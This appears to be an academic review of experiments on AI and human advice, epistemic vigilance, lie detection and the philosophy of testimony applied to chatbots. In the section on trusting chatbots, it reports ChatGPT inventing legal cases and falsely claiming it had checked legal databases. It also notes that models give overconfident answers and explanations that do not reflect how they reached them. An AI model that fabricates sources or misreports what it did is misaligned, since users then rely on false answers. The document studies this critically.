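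The chatbot mostly agreed with people, so the null result doesn't mean they ignored it. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. A chatbot that had argued for that answer might have changed donations a lot.

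The amount at risk, £97, was larger than in the other experiments. This experiment can't show whether people resist persuasion when that much is at risk, because the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade the participants. They would also have been giving away a prize they had only a chance of winning.

### Customers in a bank

Most of these participants were members of online panels. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) instead approached 137 customers in two branches of a large German savings bank in autumn 2021. The customers decided whether to invest in each of ten personal loans, saw a recommendation for each loan, and decided again. Some learned that the recommendations came from an AI, and others learned that a banker had produced them with an AI's help.

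This AI was a prediction model, not a chatbot. It was trained on about a million past loans to identify which borrowers would default, and it was right 73% of the time. It gave a verdict and a risk rating without arguing for them.

Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker had been involved. The recommendations differed for some loans, but the gap was similar for the loans where they were identical (79% against 68%). When the researchers described the joint advice as coming from a banker alone, customers followed it about as often, so they don't seem to have thought a banker and an AI together were better than a banker alone. Yang and colleagues think a human presence was reassuring, especially for riskier loans. In terms of the elaboration likelihood model, the banker was a peripheral cue.

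This result seems to conflict with the fund experiment, in which a chatbot was more persuasive than people. But that chatbot mostly explained itself and answered questions, which the bank's AI could not do. The bank's customers also made their decisions a year before ChatGPT came out, and people may have become more comfortable with AI advice since then. Neither experiment shows whether people generally prefer advice from AI or from other people.

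Using real customers in a real branch made the experiment more lifelike, but the customers had almost nothing to lose by following bad advice. The researchers gave them €100 for each loan, so they weren't investing their own savings, and promised to pay at least a tenth of participants according to one of their twenty decisions. Each decision therefore had at least a 1 in 200 chance of counting, and a €100 loss on it cost the customer about 50 cents on average.

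## Epistemic vigilance and how people decide what to believe

Customers in the German savings bank followed a recommendation more readily when a banker had helped produce it, although they couldn't directly tell whether the banker had improved it. People make such judgements whenever they hear something they can't see for themselves. Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental processes they use to judge whether a source and its claims deserve belief. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that these processes evolved together with human communication. Their theory is about people listening to other people, so it leaves open whether the same processes work on chatbots.

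Sperber and colleagues distinguish vigilance from suspicion and compare it to walking down a busy street. Pedestrians can trust each other not to collide because everyone loosely watches where the others are going. They hardly notice they are doing this until somebody lurches towards them.

### The evolutionary argument

The argument starts from the fact that communication needs both a willing speaker and a willing listener. If listening did people more harm than good, natural selection would favour those who ignored what others said, and speakers would then gain nothing by talking. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier, a co-author of the 2010 paper, compares people who ignore others in this way to cave animals that lose their sight because it has become useless.

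This premise is sound, but it holds only on average. Suppose a true statement brings a listener 1 unit of benefit and a false one costs her 4. If t is the share of statements that are true, believing everything pays when

t × 1 > (1 − t) × 4

which means when t is above 80%. Almost a fifth of what people hear could be false before they would do better to stop listening. The premise also concerns the conditions in which humans evolved, so it can't guarantee that listening to any particular stranger today is worthwhile.

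The next premise is that speakers sometimes gain by misleading. Sperber and colleagues think conflicting interests are a greater danger to listeners than honest mistakes, since other people are wrong about as often as we are and know things we don't. A listener wants the truth, but a speaker wants his words to have a certain effect on her, and a false statement will sometimes do that better. Nobody disputes that this happens, but it may not happen often. Michaelian (2013), in *The Evolution of Testimony*, cites surveys in which most people seldom lied and a few lied a great deal, though he admits this evidence is limited.

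Concluding from these premises that listeners must have ways of filtering what they hear is a bigger step. Some animals can rely on signals without filtering them. Certain gazelles jump on the spot in front of wild dogs, which shows that they are fit enough to outrun them, and the dogs can trust the signal because a lame gazelle can't produce it. Words are much easier to fake, but speakers might stay honest for other reasons, such as fear of punishment or the effort of keeping their lies consistent.

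Michaelian therefore separates two versions of the argument. In the first, communication would collapse without vigilance. In the second, it would survive, but listeners who could screen out some lies would do better than those who couldn't. The second version is easier to defend because it doesn't require lies to be common. But it does require the drawbacks of screening to be small, and questioning what people say takes effort and can offend them.

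### Four checks on a used car

Suppose a salesman tells a buyer that a used car has never been in an accident. She can consider whether he would know, whether he wants her to know the truth, whether the claim fits what she already believes, and whether he has given her good reasons to accept it.

The salesman took the car in part exchange last week, so he knows its history only from the previous owner and the paperwork. He may be an excellent judge of engines and still be a poor source on that history. Judging competence topic by topic takes effort, and Sperber and colleagues note that people often rely instead on a general impression or on someone's reputation. Reputations can mislead when several opinions share one source. If two colleagues recommend the salesman but both heard about him from the same person, their recommendations amount to one piece of evidence. People may notice this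 when they are talking to the two colleagues but miss it when an opinion has passed through hundreds of people.

His goodwill is doubtful because he earns a commission if she buys, but he may live in a small town and depend on satisfied customers. People also form impressions of someone's honesty quickly. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, people rated how trustworthy faces looked after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and these ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. Michaelian points out that this shows the impressions are fast and stable, not that they are right. For instance, people tend to trust those with baby faces, though there is no obvious reason why a baby face should indicate honesty.

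To understand the salesman's claim, the buyer has to recall some of what she knows about cars and accidents. Sperber and colleagues suggest that she checks the claim against this small set of beliefs, since comparing it with everything she knows would take too long. She has noticed that the driver's door is a slightly different red from the rest of the car, and she believes that a repainted door often means a repair after a crash. These beliefs conflict with the claim, so she has to reject the claim, decide that she was wrong about the door, or trust the salesman less, depending on which belief she holds least firmly. A buyer who knows nothing about paintwork could look at the same door and notice no conflict.

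The salesman sees her looking at it and explains that a vandal scratched the door and the previous owner had it resprayed. He shows her the invoice. She still has to trust the invoice, but she doesn't have to take his word for the conclusion, because she can see for herself that a scratch would explain the colour. Sperber and colleagues think that reasoning evolved largely for exchanges like this one, in which speakers offer arguments to convince wary listeners and listeners judge those arguments. If so, it makes sense that people look mainly for arguments on their own side. This habit is a handicap for someone thinking alone, but it works well when two people disagree and both want the right answer.

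The salesman wants a sale, so he may give her a genuine invoice for the door and keep quiet about the bent chassis. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, model listeners who face this problem. Their example is a researcher funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. Checking each statement for truth would reveal nothing wrong, so the listener has to ask why the speaker chose these facts and not others.

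### Evidence from children and from advice

Children start checking what people tell them at an early age. According to studies that Sperber and colleagues review, 16-month-olds notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly, and by the age of two, children often try to correct statements they think are false.

Children learn to judge goodwill more slowly. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) found that three-year-olds preferred to believe a kind puppet over a mean one. But when the experimenters described a puppet as a liar, only children of four and older understood that what it told them was false. Clément and colleagues ran similar experiments on competence, in which one puppet gave correct answers and another gave strange ones. Four- and five-year-olds tended to prefer the accurate puppet, but they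 trusted their own eyes when it contradicted what they saw.

Michaelian objects that the experimenters gave the children the information they needed, either by describing the puppets or by showing them getting things right and wrong. The studies show that children use such information, not that they can spot a liar without it. This is a fair criticism of the claim that children can detect dishonesty, but it is weaker against the claim that they can judge competence, because people normally find out who is competent by seeing how often they are right.

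Adults are often too cautious about trusting others. In experiments on advice, people make an estimate, see someone else's and can then revise their own. They usually revise it less than they should, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, acknowledges that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but suggests that they are following a habit that protects them outside the laboratory, where trusting too much can be disastrous.

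Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose an adviser is as accurate as the person she advises, their errors are independent, and each estimate has an average squared error of 1. Moving halfway towards the advice cuts that error to 0.50, and moving only a third of the way cuts it to 0.56, so caution adds little error. If the adviser's typical error is three times as large, moving halfway raises the average squared error to 2.50, while moving a third of the way raises it to 1.44. Someone who couldn't tell good advisers from bad ones would do better to move a third of the way as long as more than one adviser in twenty was that bad.

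In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan tested whether people discount advice because they fear dishonesty. Two players answered the same questions in turn. The second player then saw either the first player's advice or the first player's actual answer, and could revise her own answer. Competition encouraged dishonest advice and made people less willing to use information from the other player.

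Fear of dishonesty doesn't seem to be the main reason for the discounting, though. According to Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, people in that study moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% of the way towards answers they had "spied". Players who don't know they are being spied on have no reason to write down a false answer, so people discounted honest but fallible answers nearly as much as advice that might have been a lie. These are averages, and the gap may have been wider when the players were competing.

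### Learning from someone with a motive

Oktar and colleagues put the judgement of goodwill into mathematical form in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, and Wu and colleagues set out the equations. The listener works out what different kinds of speaker would say in each possible situation, then reasons backwards from what this speaker did say. A speaker values an outcome at

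λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's gain)

where λ (lambda) is his benevolence. It is 0 if he cares only about himself and 1 if he cares only about her. He expects her to do what he recommends, and the more he values the result of saying something, the likelier he is to say it.

Take the used car again, with invented numbers. The buyer thinks the car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one would be worth £500 more to her than its price, and a bad one £500 less. The salesman knows which it is, and he can recommend it or warn her off. If a sale is worth V pounds to him by the formula above, let the chance that he recommends the car be

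1 / (1 + e^(−V/100))

He then recommends it half the time when V is zero and 99% of the time when V is £500. The last column of the table shows what she can infer from his recommendation by Bayes' rule.

| Salesman | Recommends a good car | Recommends a bad car | Chance that a car he recommends is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commission, weighs her gain and his own equally | 92% | 8% | 92% |
| £500 commission, weighs her gain and his own equally | 99% | 50% | 67% |
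| £500 commission, cares only about himself | 99% | 99% | 50% |

In the second row, the salesman's £500 gain from selling a bad car offsets her £500 loss, so he is indifferent between recommending it and not. In the third row, he recommends every car, so she learns nothing from his recommendation.

A buyer seldom knows how benevolent a salesman is, but the model can include that uncertainty. If she thinks he is equally likely to be the second or the third kind, his recommendation raises the chance that the car is good from 50% to 57%. A warning against his own interest is much more informative. If the second salesman told her not to buy, that chance would fall to about 1%, compared with 8% if the salesman without a commission said the same.

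Oktar and colleagues tested the model on people in that paper and in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025). Participants judged options recommended by four characters, who differed in how close they were to the participant and in what they stood to gain. As the model predicts, participants were more vigilant when a character would profit from influencing them.

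But people don't always match this ideal listener. *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026) had learners guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues, and reported limits on how well the learners reasoned when the clues were random or deliberately misleading. The model also helps only a buyer who knows about the commission. A buyer who doesn't would reason just as carefully and conclude that the car was 92% likely to be good, when the right figure was 67%.

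### Believing by default

An older line of research suggests that people initially believe what they are told and only afterward consider whether it is true. Sperber and colleagues describe a representative experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, in which participants tried to learn invented facts about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star". Shortly after each sentence, a signal told them whether it was true or false, and sometimes the researchers distracted them during the signal. Gilbert predicted that if understanding a sentence means accepting it, distracted people would fail to "unbelieve" the false ones and would later remember them as true, and the results matched his prediction.

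Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had reason to care what a Monishna was. Learning that it isn't a star tells a person nothing else, so keeping track of it would waste effort. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the experiment in 2005 with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic acceptance. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites further evidence from reading experiments that people slow down at claims that contradict what they know, even when their task requires them to ignore the contradiction.

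The Hopi sentences were unusual because they didn't matter to anyone and the participants knew nothing that could contradict them. Gilbert's result may well hold for statements like that but not for belief in general.

Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, makes the more modest claim that people are inclined to believe each other and that this usually serves them well. Much of the support comes from lie detection studies, in which people typically watch videos of strangers and judge whether each one is lying. They are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review is the usual source for the figure, and Michaelian takes an almost identical one from a later survey by Vrij.

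People are bad at detecting lies partly because liars show few signs of lying. Of 46 studies that tested whether liars avert their gaze more than truth-tellers, 5 found that they do, 6 found the reverse and 35 found no relationship. Yet in a study across 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Training and experience don't help much, and police officers detect lies about as badly as everyone else.

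Levine explains the 54% accuracy rate by supposing that a few liars give themselves away and the rest are undetectable. If half of all statements were lies and listeners believed everyone except the obvious liars, they would be right about every honest statement. They would then need to catch only 8% of the lies to reach 54% overall.

The score also depends on how many people are lying. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a listener believes 75% of true statements and 67% of lies. When half of all statements are lies, she is right 54% of the time. When only one in ten is a lie, she is right 71% of the time, though she is no better at telling them apart. Someone who believed everybody would then be right 90% of the time. If most people are honest, a listener who is poor at detecting lies does worse by trying, because she rejects more truths than lies.

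Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, drew a similar conclusion from the research, arguing that monitoring speakers for signs of dishonesty is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. (When a person is justified in believing what someone tells her is a further, philosophical question.)

That conclusion covers only a small part of what the theory of vigilance describes. A person watching a stranger on video doesn't know the speaker's track record, often doesn't know what he stands to gain, and usually knows nothing about the events. She has only his manner to judge by, which is a poor guide. Some critics of the research have argued that people would do better with speakers they know, but Michaelian answers that studies of couples and other close relationships don't support this. Still, knowing a person's mannerisms is different from knowing facts that contradict his story,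 and Levine himself puts more weight on what people say, in its context, than on how they behave while saying it.

### Why most speakers are honest

If listeners are so bad at catching lies, something else must keep communication reliable. Michaelian thinks it is mainly speakers' honesty. Lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, because the liar has to invent a consistent story and suppress the real one. It also makes most people uncomfortable, and liars who are caught may lose the trust of their friends or customers. So listeners mostly believe what they are told and pay closer attention only when someone behaves oddly.

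In his reply, *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), Sperber argues that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of vigilance. A low rate of lying therefore doesn't show that vigilance is unimportant, just as a low rate of fare-dodging doesn't show that ticket inspectors are unnecessary.

Whether that works depends on the chance of being caught. If the salesman gains £500 by lying about the accident and would lose £5,000 in future business if the lie came out, he should tell the truth when the chance of exposure is above 10%. It makes no difference to him whether the buyer reads the lie in his face or her mechanic finds filler under the paint a month later.

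Michaelian agrees that people often uncover lies afterwards, from physical evidence or from what others tell them, but he limits vigilance to detecting deception as it happens. If vigilance also includes checking later, remembering who lied and warning others, he and Sperber are closer than they appear. They still disagree about how honest people would be if nobody could ever find them out. Watson and Morgan's players became less honest when they were competing, which suggests that incentives matter as well as habit. But they were playing a game, and people may feel less guilty about misleading an opponent than a customer.

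### Mercier's case against gullibility

Mercier defends listeners most strongly. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) argues that people are not "strongly gullible", meaning that they don't accept harmful messages out of undue deference. In his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he prefers the term "open vigilance" because he thinks vigilance mainly serves to let people accept more, not less.

In the interview, Mercier argues that our ancestors more likely started out distrustful and learned to trust than started out gullible and slowly learned to doubt in an arms race. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points out where something is, since they live among others they have little reason to trust. Humans take in vastly more information from each other than any other great ape does, which became possible only because they learned to tell good information from bad. If people lost this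 ability, he would expect them to become stubborn rather than gullible.

Mercier also cites experiments on how people respond to good arguments. When a logic problem has a tempting wrong answer, most people get it wrong and feel sure they are right, but they change their minds quite easily when someone shows them the correct solution. On political questions they change their views less, but almost always in the direction of the evidence. He knows of only two documented cases of people moving the other way, one involving supporters of the Iraq War who learned that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction.

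This is good evidence that people respond to reasons, but weaker evidence that they are hard to mislead, because someone can respond sensibly to a reason that turns out to be false. For example, a buyer might accept a forged invoice because it looks genuine.

Mercier distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide what people do, from reflective beliefs, which they may profess without acting on them. For example, a woman whose husband says he will be home tonight plans her evening around it. A man who joins a flat-Earth group, by contrast, may mainly enjoy the company and the feeling of doing research. Mercier explains opposition to vaccines differently. In every society that has tried vaccination, many people dislike the idea of injecting something related to a disease into a healthy baby, and only the reasons they give vary. People once said that smallpox inoculation would turn a child into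 a cow. Mercier argues that the dislike comes first and that the stories people repeat are mostly justifications for it.

This defence doesn't fit every case, since someone who sends her savings to a fraudster has acted on what he told her. And if researchers classify a belief as reflective only after seeing that nobody acted on it, the distinction can't be evidence that people's serious beliefs are sound.

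In Mercier's account of advertising, the stakes for shoppers are often low. Many brands of toothpaste or milk are almost identical, so a shopper swayed by an advert loses practically nothing, while the company may gain a great deal. In *Book Review*, a post about Mercier's book on the blog Traditions of Conflict, the reviewer agrees that such shoppers aren't gullible, but adds that their readiness to follow small cues gives manipulators an opportunity.

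### What this implies for salience and stakes

The theory predicts that people will resist a claim more when they already know a lot about its subject, because they have more beliefs that could conflict with it. This fits the idea that American voters were hard to persuade about Trump because they had heard so much about him. But a content check only compares a claim with what a person already believes, and those beliefs may be false. Someone with many false beliefs about vaccines will easily accept a false claim that agrees with them, and will find more to object to in an accurate leaflet than someone who has never thought about vaccines. Salience should therefore protect people only to the extent that it has given them relevant beliefs, and only against claims that conflict with those beliefs.

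People should also put more effort into judging a claim when a mistake would do them more harm. Sperber and colleagues observe that someone who hears a radio report about a sport she doesn't follow has no reason to try to work out whether it is true. The exam experiment fits this prediction, since students who might have to sit the exam paid more attention to the quality of the arguments. However, the theory doesn't specify how much more effort to expect, and people can only use the checks available to them.

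The content check fails on unfamiliar topics. Kubsch points out that people can't test a claim for coherence without some prior knowledge of the subject. Without that knowledge, they have to rely on the speaker's apparent competence and goodwill, or on whether the reasons sound right. A worker who must choose between two obscure pension funds is in this position. She has every reason to be careful, but if she can't find independent information, she will study the adviser instead. A confident adviser with good credentials and a hidden commission could persuade her easily, perhaps more easily than he could persuade a customer who had followed the funds for years and had only a few pounds to invest.

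These predictions are difficult to test by measuring persuasion alone, because a supporter of the theory can attribute a rejected claim to vigilance and an accepted one to a good argument. Researchers have to decide beforehand which claims are accurate and then measure discernment, which is how much more readily people accept accurate claims than inaccurate ones. By this measure, a person who believes 90% of accurate claims and 50% of false ones is more vigilant than one who believes 30% of both.

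## Trust in testimony and whether a chatbot can give it

Epistemic vigilance describes how people filter what they hear. Philosophers ask a different question, which is when a belief based on testimony (someone's word) is justified, meaning that the believer has adequate grounds for it. Someone can have excellent grounds for believing a liar and poor grounds for believing an honest expert. Most philosophers agree that people would know very little without testimony, as Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony*, but they disagree about how and when people can learn from it.

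### Whether listeners need reasons

In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a traveller who has just arrived in a new country asks a stranger for directions to her hotel. He tells her it is three blocks down the road. She knows nothing about him, yet it seems reasonable for her to believe him.

Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on other people's word. The view goes back to David Hume, and Elizabeth Fricker is one of its best-known modern defenders. Reductionists worry mainly about gullibility. Speakers lie and make mistakes, and if listeners could believe them without any evidence of their reliability, a reader could believe an anonymous blogger merely because she had noticed nothing wrong with the post. Reductionists think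 that would be irresponsible. They also argue that the evidence can't just be more testimony, because the same question would arise about whoever supplied it. It must ultimately come from what the listener has perceived, remembered or worked out for herself, which is how the view "reduces" testimony to other sources of knowledge.

Global reductionists think a listener needs evidence that people mostly tell the truth before she is justified in believing what she is told. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody has checked enough to know this. Most people have never confirmed much history or medicine for themselves, and someone who confirms Alice's report by asking Bill then needs a reason to believe Bill. Testimony also varies too much for a single average to be useful, since a friend who is nearly always right about which music he likes may be unreliable about politics.

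Fricker's local version requires evidence only about this speaker, on this subject and this occasion. That avoids the circle, because someone whose friend claims to have a new puppy can go and look. But it seems too strict for the traveller, who knows nothing of the stranger's record, and for three-year-olds, who have hardly any evidence that their parents are reliable. Kenyon replies that a listener who knows little about the speaker can still use the context, such as the fact that a stranger in the street has little to gain by sending her the wrong way. Fricker makes an exception for young children. Michaelian and others also object that people are so bad at spotting lies that they would seldom have the evidence local reductionists demand, though Sperber disputes this.

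Anti-reductionists, such as Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and Coady more recently, think that a listener may believe what she hears unless she has a reason to doubt it. Reid compared testimony with perception. People may trust their eyes until something, such as odd lighting, suggests a mistake. They don't first have to prove that their eyes are reliable, and any proof would itself rely on sight. Reid thought that people also have a natural tendency to tell the truth, a tendency to believe others, and some sense of when not to. So whatever entitles them to trust their eyes by default should also entitle them to trust each other.

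The usual objection to believing testimony by default is that it permits too much. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no reason to doubt the report or to accept it, and believing it would be foolish. Some anti-reductionists reply that only listeners who are alert to signs of trouble may believe by default. This works well for blogs, because an alert reader knows how much nonsense people post. It works less well for the aliens, because a reader who knows nothing about them doesn't know what signs to look for.

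Lackey takes a middle position. The listener needs some reasons of her own, but only enough that believing the speaker is not irrational, and the speaker must actually be reliable. The traveller's belief meets these conditions if the stranger knows the area. The notebook reader's belief does not, because the reader has no reasons for it.

One drawback is that two people with equally good evidence can differ in what they are justified in believing. Barnett raised this problem for a related view. A driver hears about the traffic on one road from a reliable person and about another road from an unreliable person, and she can't tell which person is reliable. It would be odd if she were justified in believing only one of the reports.

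In ordinary conversation these views usually lead to the same conclusion, because adults have a lifetime of experience with other people. Their conclusions differ more for unfamiliar kinds of speaker. Reid's argument for anti-reductionism relies on human nature, so it gives no reason to extend the benefit of the doubt to a language model. A reductionist can treat a chatbot like any other speaker and ask for evidence that it is reliable.

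### Giving one's word

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think that these accounts miss what is special about telling someone something. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that the person who left it was there, whether or not he meant to leave it. A friend who tells someone that the shop is open, however, gives her word, and she intends the listener to have a reason to believe her because he recognises that she is giving it. On this assurance view, the speaker vouches for the claim, and the listener can hold her responsible if the shop is shut.

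But suppose Evelyn overhears the conversation. The friend hasn't assured her of anything, yet she knows as much about the friend's reliability as the intended listener does. Her belief seems just as well justified, so it is hard to see what the assurance added. A defender can reply that only the intended listener has a right to complain if the friend was wrong. That is true, but it concerns what the friend owes and to whom, and has no bearing on whether the shop is open. The view is also demanding for young children, who learn from their parents years before they can follow one person's intentions about another person's thoughts.

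Even if assurance adds nothing to the evidence, it changes the relationship between speaker and listener. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on them. According to legend, Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had overslept, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them. Similarly, a stuck fuel gauge can leave a driver stranded, but only a person can betray her, for example by lying about having filled the tank.

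### Informants and sources of information

Edward Craig drew a related distinction between informants, who tell people things, and sources of information, from which people can work things out. The same person can be both. A man who slurs that he hasn't had a drink all evening is a poor informant but an excellent source of information, because his slurring suggests that he has been drinking. Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker) later developed the distinction, and *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) applies it to AI.

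| Where the claim comes from | Who makes the claim | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Nobody | The maker, if the instrument is faulty |
| Stranger giving directions | The stranger | The stranger |
| Encyclopedia | Its authors and editors | Its authors and editors |
| Chatbot | Disputed | Often unclear |

A thermometer is only a source of information. Its owner may wonder whether it is accurate, but not whether it is honest. A stranger who gives a traveller directions is an informant, because the traveller can ask how he knows the way and blame him if he misleads her for fun.

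An encyclopedia is harder to classify. A book can't tell anyone anything, but its authors can, and readers take their word even without knowing their names. The authors needn't all believe everything in the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a United Nations population report by a commission whose members divided up the research. The report could contain a comparison of North, Central and South America that no member believed, or had full evidence for, until the report came out, and the comparison would still seem to be the commission's testimony.

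Even a single speaker may not need to believe what she says for others to learn from it. Lackey describes a creationist teacher who tells her class that humans evolved from an earlier species, as she has read in textbooks, although she doesn't believe it. Her pupils still seem to learn a fact from her. So even if a chatbot has no beliefs, that alone doesn't show that people can't gain knowledge from it.

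People often treat chatbots as informants. Petruzella points out that they argue with them, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive, which nobody does with a thermometer. But the way people treat a machine doesn't settle what it is. (People swear at printers.)

### Whether anyone stands behind the answer

Sparrow and Flenady argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that a machine can't testify because it can't take responsibility for what it produces. They start from Robert Brandom's theory that asserting something means committing oneself to defend it and act accordingly. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run. The child doesn't grasp what the words commit him to, so he can't really mean them. Sparrow and Flenady add the common view that machines can't be morally responsible for anything,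 and infer that machines can't make assertions and so can't testify. They conclude that a machine's outputs can justify a belief only when people accept responsibility for them.

This conclusion seems too strong. Someone who finds four old thermometers in a shed, all reading 3°C, has good reason to think it is cold, even if nobody accepts responsibility for any of them. The argument is more convincing as a reason to think that a chatbot's answer is not testimony by itself. It also suggests how the answer could become testimony. If a hospital checks it and publishes it under its own name, patients can take the hospital's word for it.

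*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) makes a similar point about people and institutions that take up a model's output. It describes language models as inheriting "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". Much of their training text came from people telling each other things, but the paper predicts that training preserves general patterns of writing more consistently than it preserves who said what or which claims there was reason to doubt.

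Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, bases his argument on respect instead. When people share knowledge in the normal way, the speaker considers the listener's purpose, and a listener who benefits ought to show consideration in return. But nobody owes a language model such consideration, so Almotahari infers that the model can't have shown any and therefore can't make assertions. He allows that people might still learn from it as they learn from a reliable clock.

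Freiman and Miller, who think that machines can make assertions, give the example of an airport announcement. Passengers learn from it in the same way whether an employee or a computer produces it. That seems right, but in either case passengers can blame the airport if the announcement is wrong, so the example may show only that an airport can testify through a computer.

In *Real and Fake Testimony*, Elizabeth Fricker (2023) calls both ChatGPT's output and a phone's spoken directions "fake testimony". Fake testimony imitates an act of telling and has the effect its makers intended, but no one is telling anyone anything. She recognises that whether this makes it any worse at spreading information is a separate question.

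Petruzella objects that people treat AI testimony inconsistently. They accept or dispute a chatbot's answers about history or logic on their merits, as testimony, but when it says "I find this problem interesting", they dismiss the sentence without considering whether it might be true. Petruzella argues that people who treat a chatbot as an informant on most subjects are committed to considering what it says on the others, unless they have a principled reason for an exception. The usual reason, that a chatbot only reproduces patterns from its training text, applies as much to its answers about history as to its reports of feelings.

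Petruzella thinks the best objection is that the two kinds of claim have different origins. Historians had evidence for what they wrote, and a model trained on their work can pass on their conclusions. Descriptions of human feelings give a model the words for feelings, but no access to any states of its own. He replies that human reports of feelings don't rest on external evidence either. He adds that people trust a chatbot's factual answers because they can check them, not because they have traced the answers' origins.

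I think the point about checking helps Petruzella's opponents. If people trust a chatbot's facts because they can check them, they have a good reason to treat its reports of feelings differently. Petruzella is more convincing about another double standard. People tend to accept a chatbot's denial that it has feelings and explain away its claims to have them, although training could have produced either. He also accepts that people could be consistent in the other direction, by treating everything a chatbot produces as data. They would then have to test the chatbot as they would an instrument.

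### Why the usual checks fail

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, considers five ways of deciding whether to believe a claim online and argues that chatbots undermine all of them to some extent.

One way to decide whether to trust testimony is to rely on established authorities. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be an authority, because it models what people write and has no independent connection to what the writing is about. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do.

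People also judge a writer by style. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because it is hard to learn the language without learning some of the subject. A chatbot's training gives it the language whether or not it gets the physics right, so its style is not good evidence that what it says about physics is correct.

Readers can still reject absurd claims. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", it answered that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Readers can see that this is wrong without knowing the thesis, because the names don't match. Accepting a claim because it sounds plausible is riskier. Magnus would accept a plausible claim from a person who sincerely asserted it, especially if the stakes were low, but a chatbot gives no dependable sign of whether it is reporting a fact or guessing.

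Another method is calibration, or testing a source on things one already knows. This works with people because it would be a coincidence if someone else's knowledge ran out exactly where one's own did. But ChatGPT could do well on a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science and then give a terrible answer about a closely related thesis.

Finally, people can compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that someone who will consult conventional sources anyway may not need the chatbot.

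These examples date from 2023, and some of the problems have eased since. Many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, so a reader can open the page and judge it in the usual way. Calibration also works better the more evenly a model performs across neighbouring topics. Style is still a problem, because a better model makes fewer mistakes but can write them as fluently as its correct answers.

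### Relying on a track record

The best reply to these doubts is that people can rely on a good track record even if nobody vouches for the answer. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. On this view, an AI system's outputs can be justified even if it has no understanding or intentions, as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

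Suppose someone asks a chatbot 1,000 questions about drug doses, checks the answers against a reference book and finds that 970 are right. A user who knows this and asks a similar question can be about 97% confident in the answer. If her neighbour vouches for his answers but is right only 80% of the time, she should prefer the chatbot's. She gains accuracy but gives up the chance to hold anyone responsible for the answer. Reductionists have no reason to object, since the chatbot's record is the kind of evidence they require.

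It is hard to know which record applies because, as Magnus points out, a chatbot's accuracy varies with the version, the topic and the wording of the question. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 questions were about common drugs, with 891 right answers, and 100 were about rare combinations, with 79 right. The overall figure is still 97%, but someone asking about a rare combination should be only 79% confident. A chatbot will answer almost anything and, unlike a thermometer, has no stated range within which it can be trusted, so its user has to find out where it becomes unreliable.

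A chatbot's track record can also mislead when its purpose changes. In the *Science* study, for instance, telling one version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence made its claims less accurate. Accuracy on neutral questions is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will be accurate when its operator wants to win an argument or sell something.

Marchal and colleagues therefore want more than good test results. They propose that an AI system should be able to give the evidence for a claim and state what would invalidate its conclusion. They also want it to be honest about the limits of its knowledge, though they acknowledge that current models tend to be overconfident. An explanation helps only if it reflects how the system reached its answer, and they note that current models can give plausible explanations that don't reflect this process.

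### Whether stakes affect knowledge

A source doesn't become more or less reliable when the person using it has more to lose. Some philosophers think that higher stakes can still change what that person knows.

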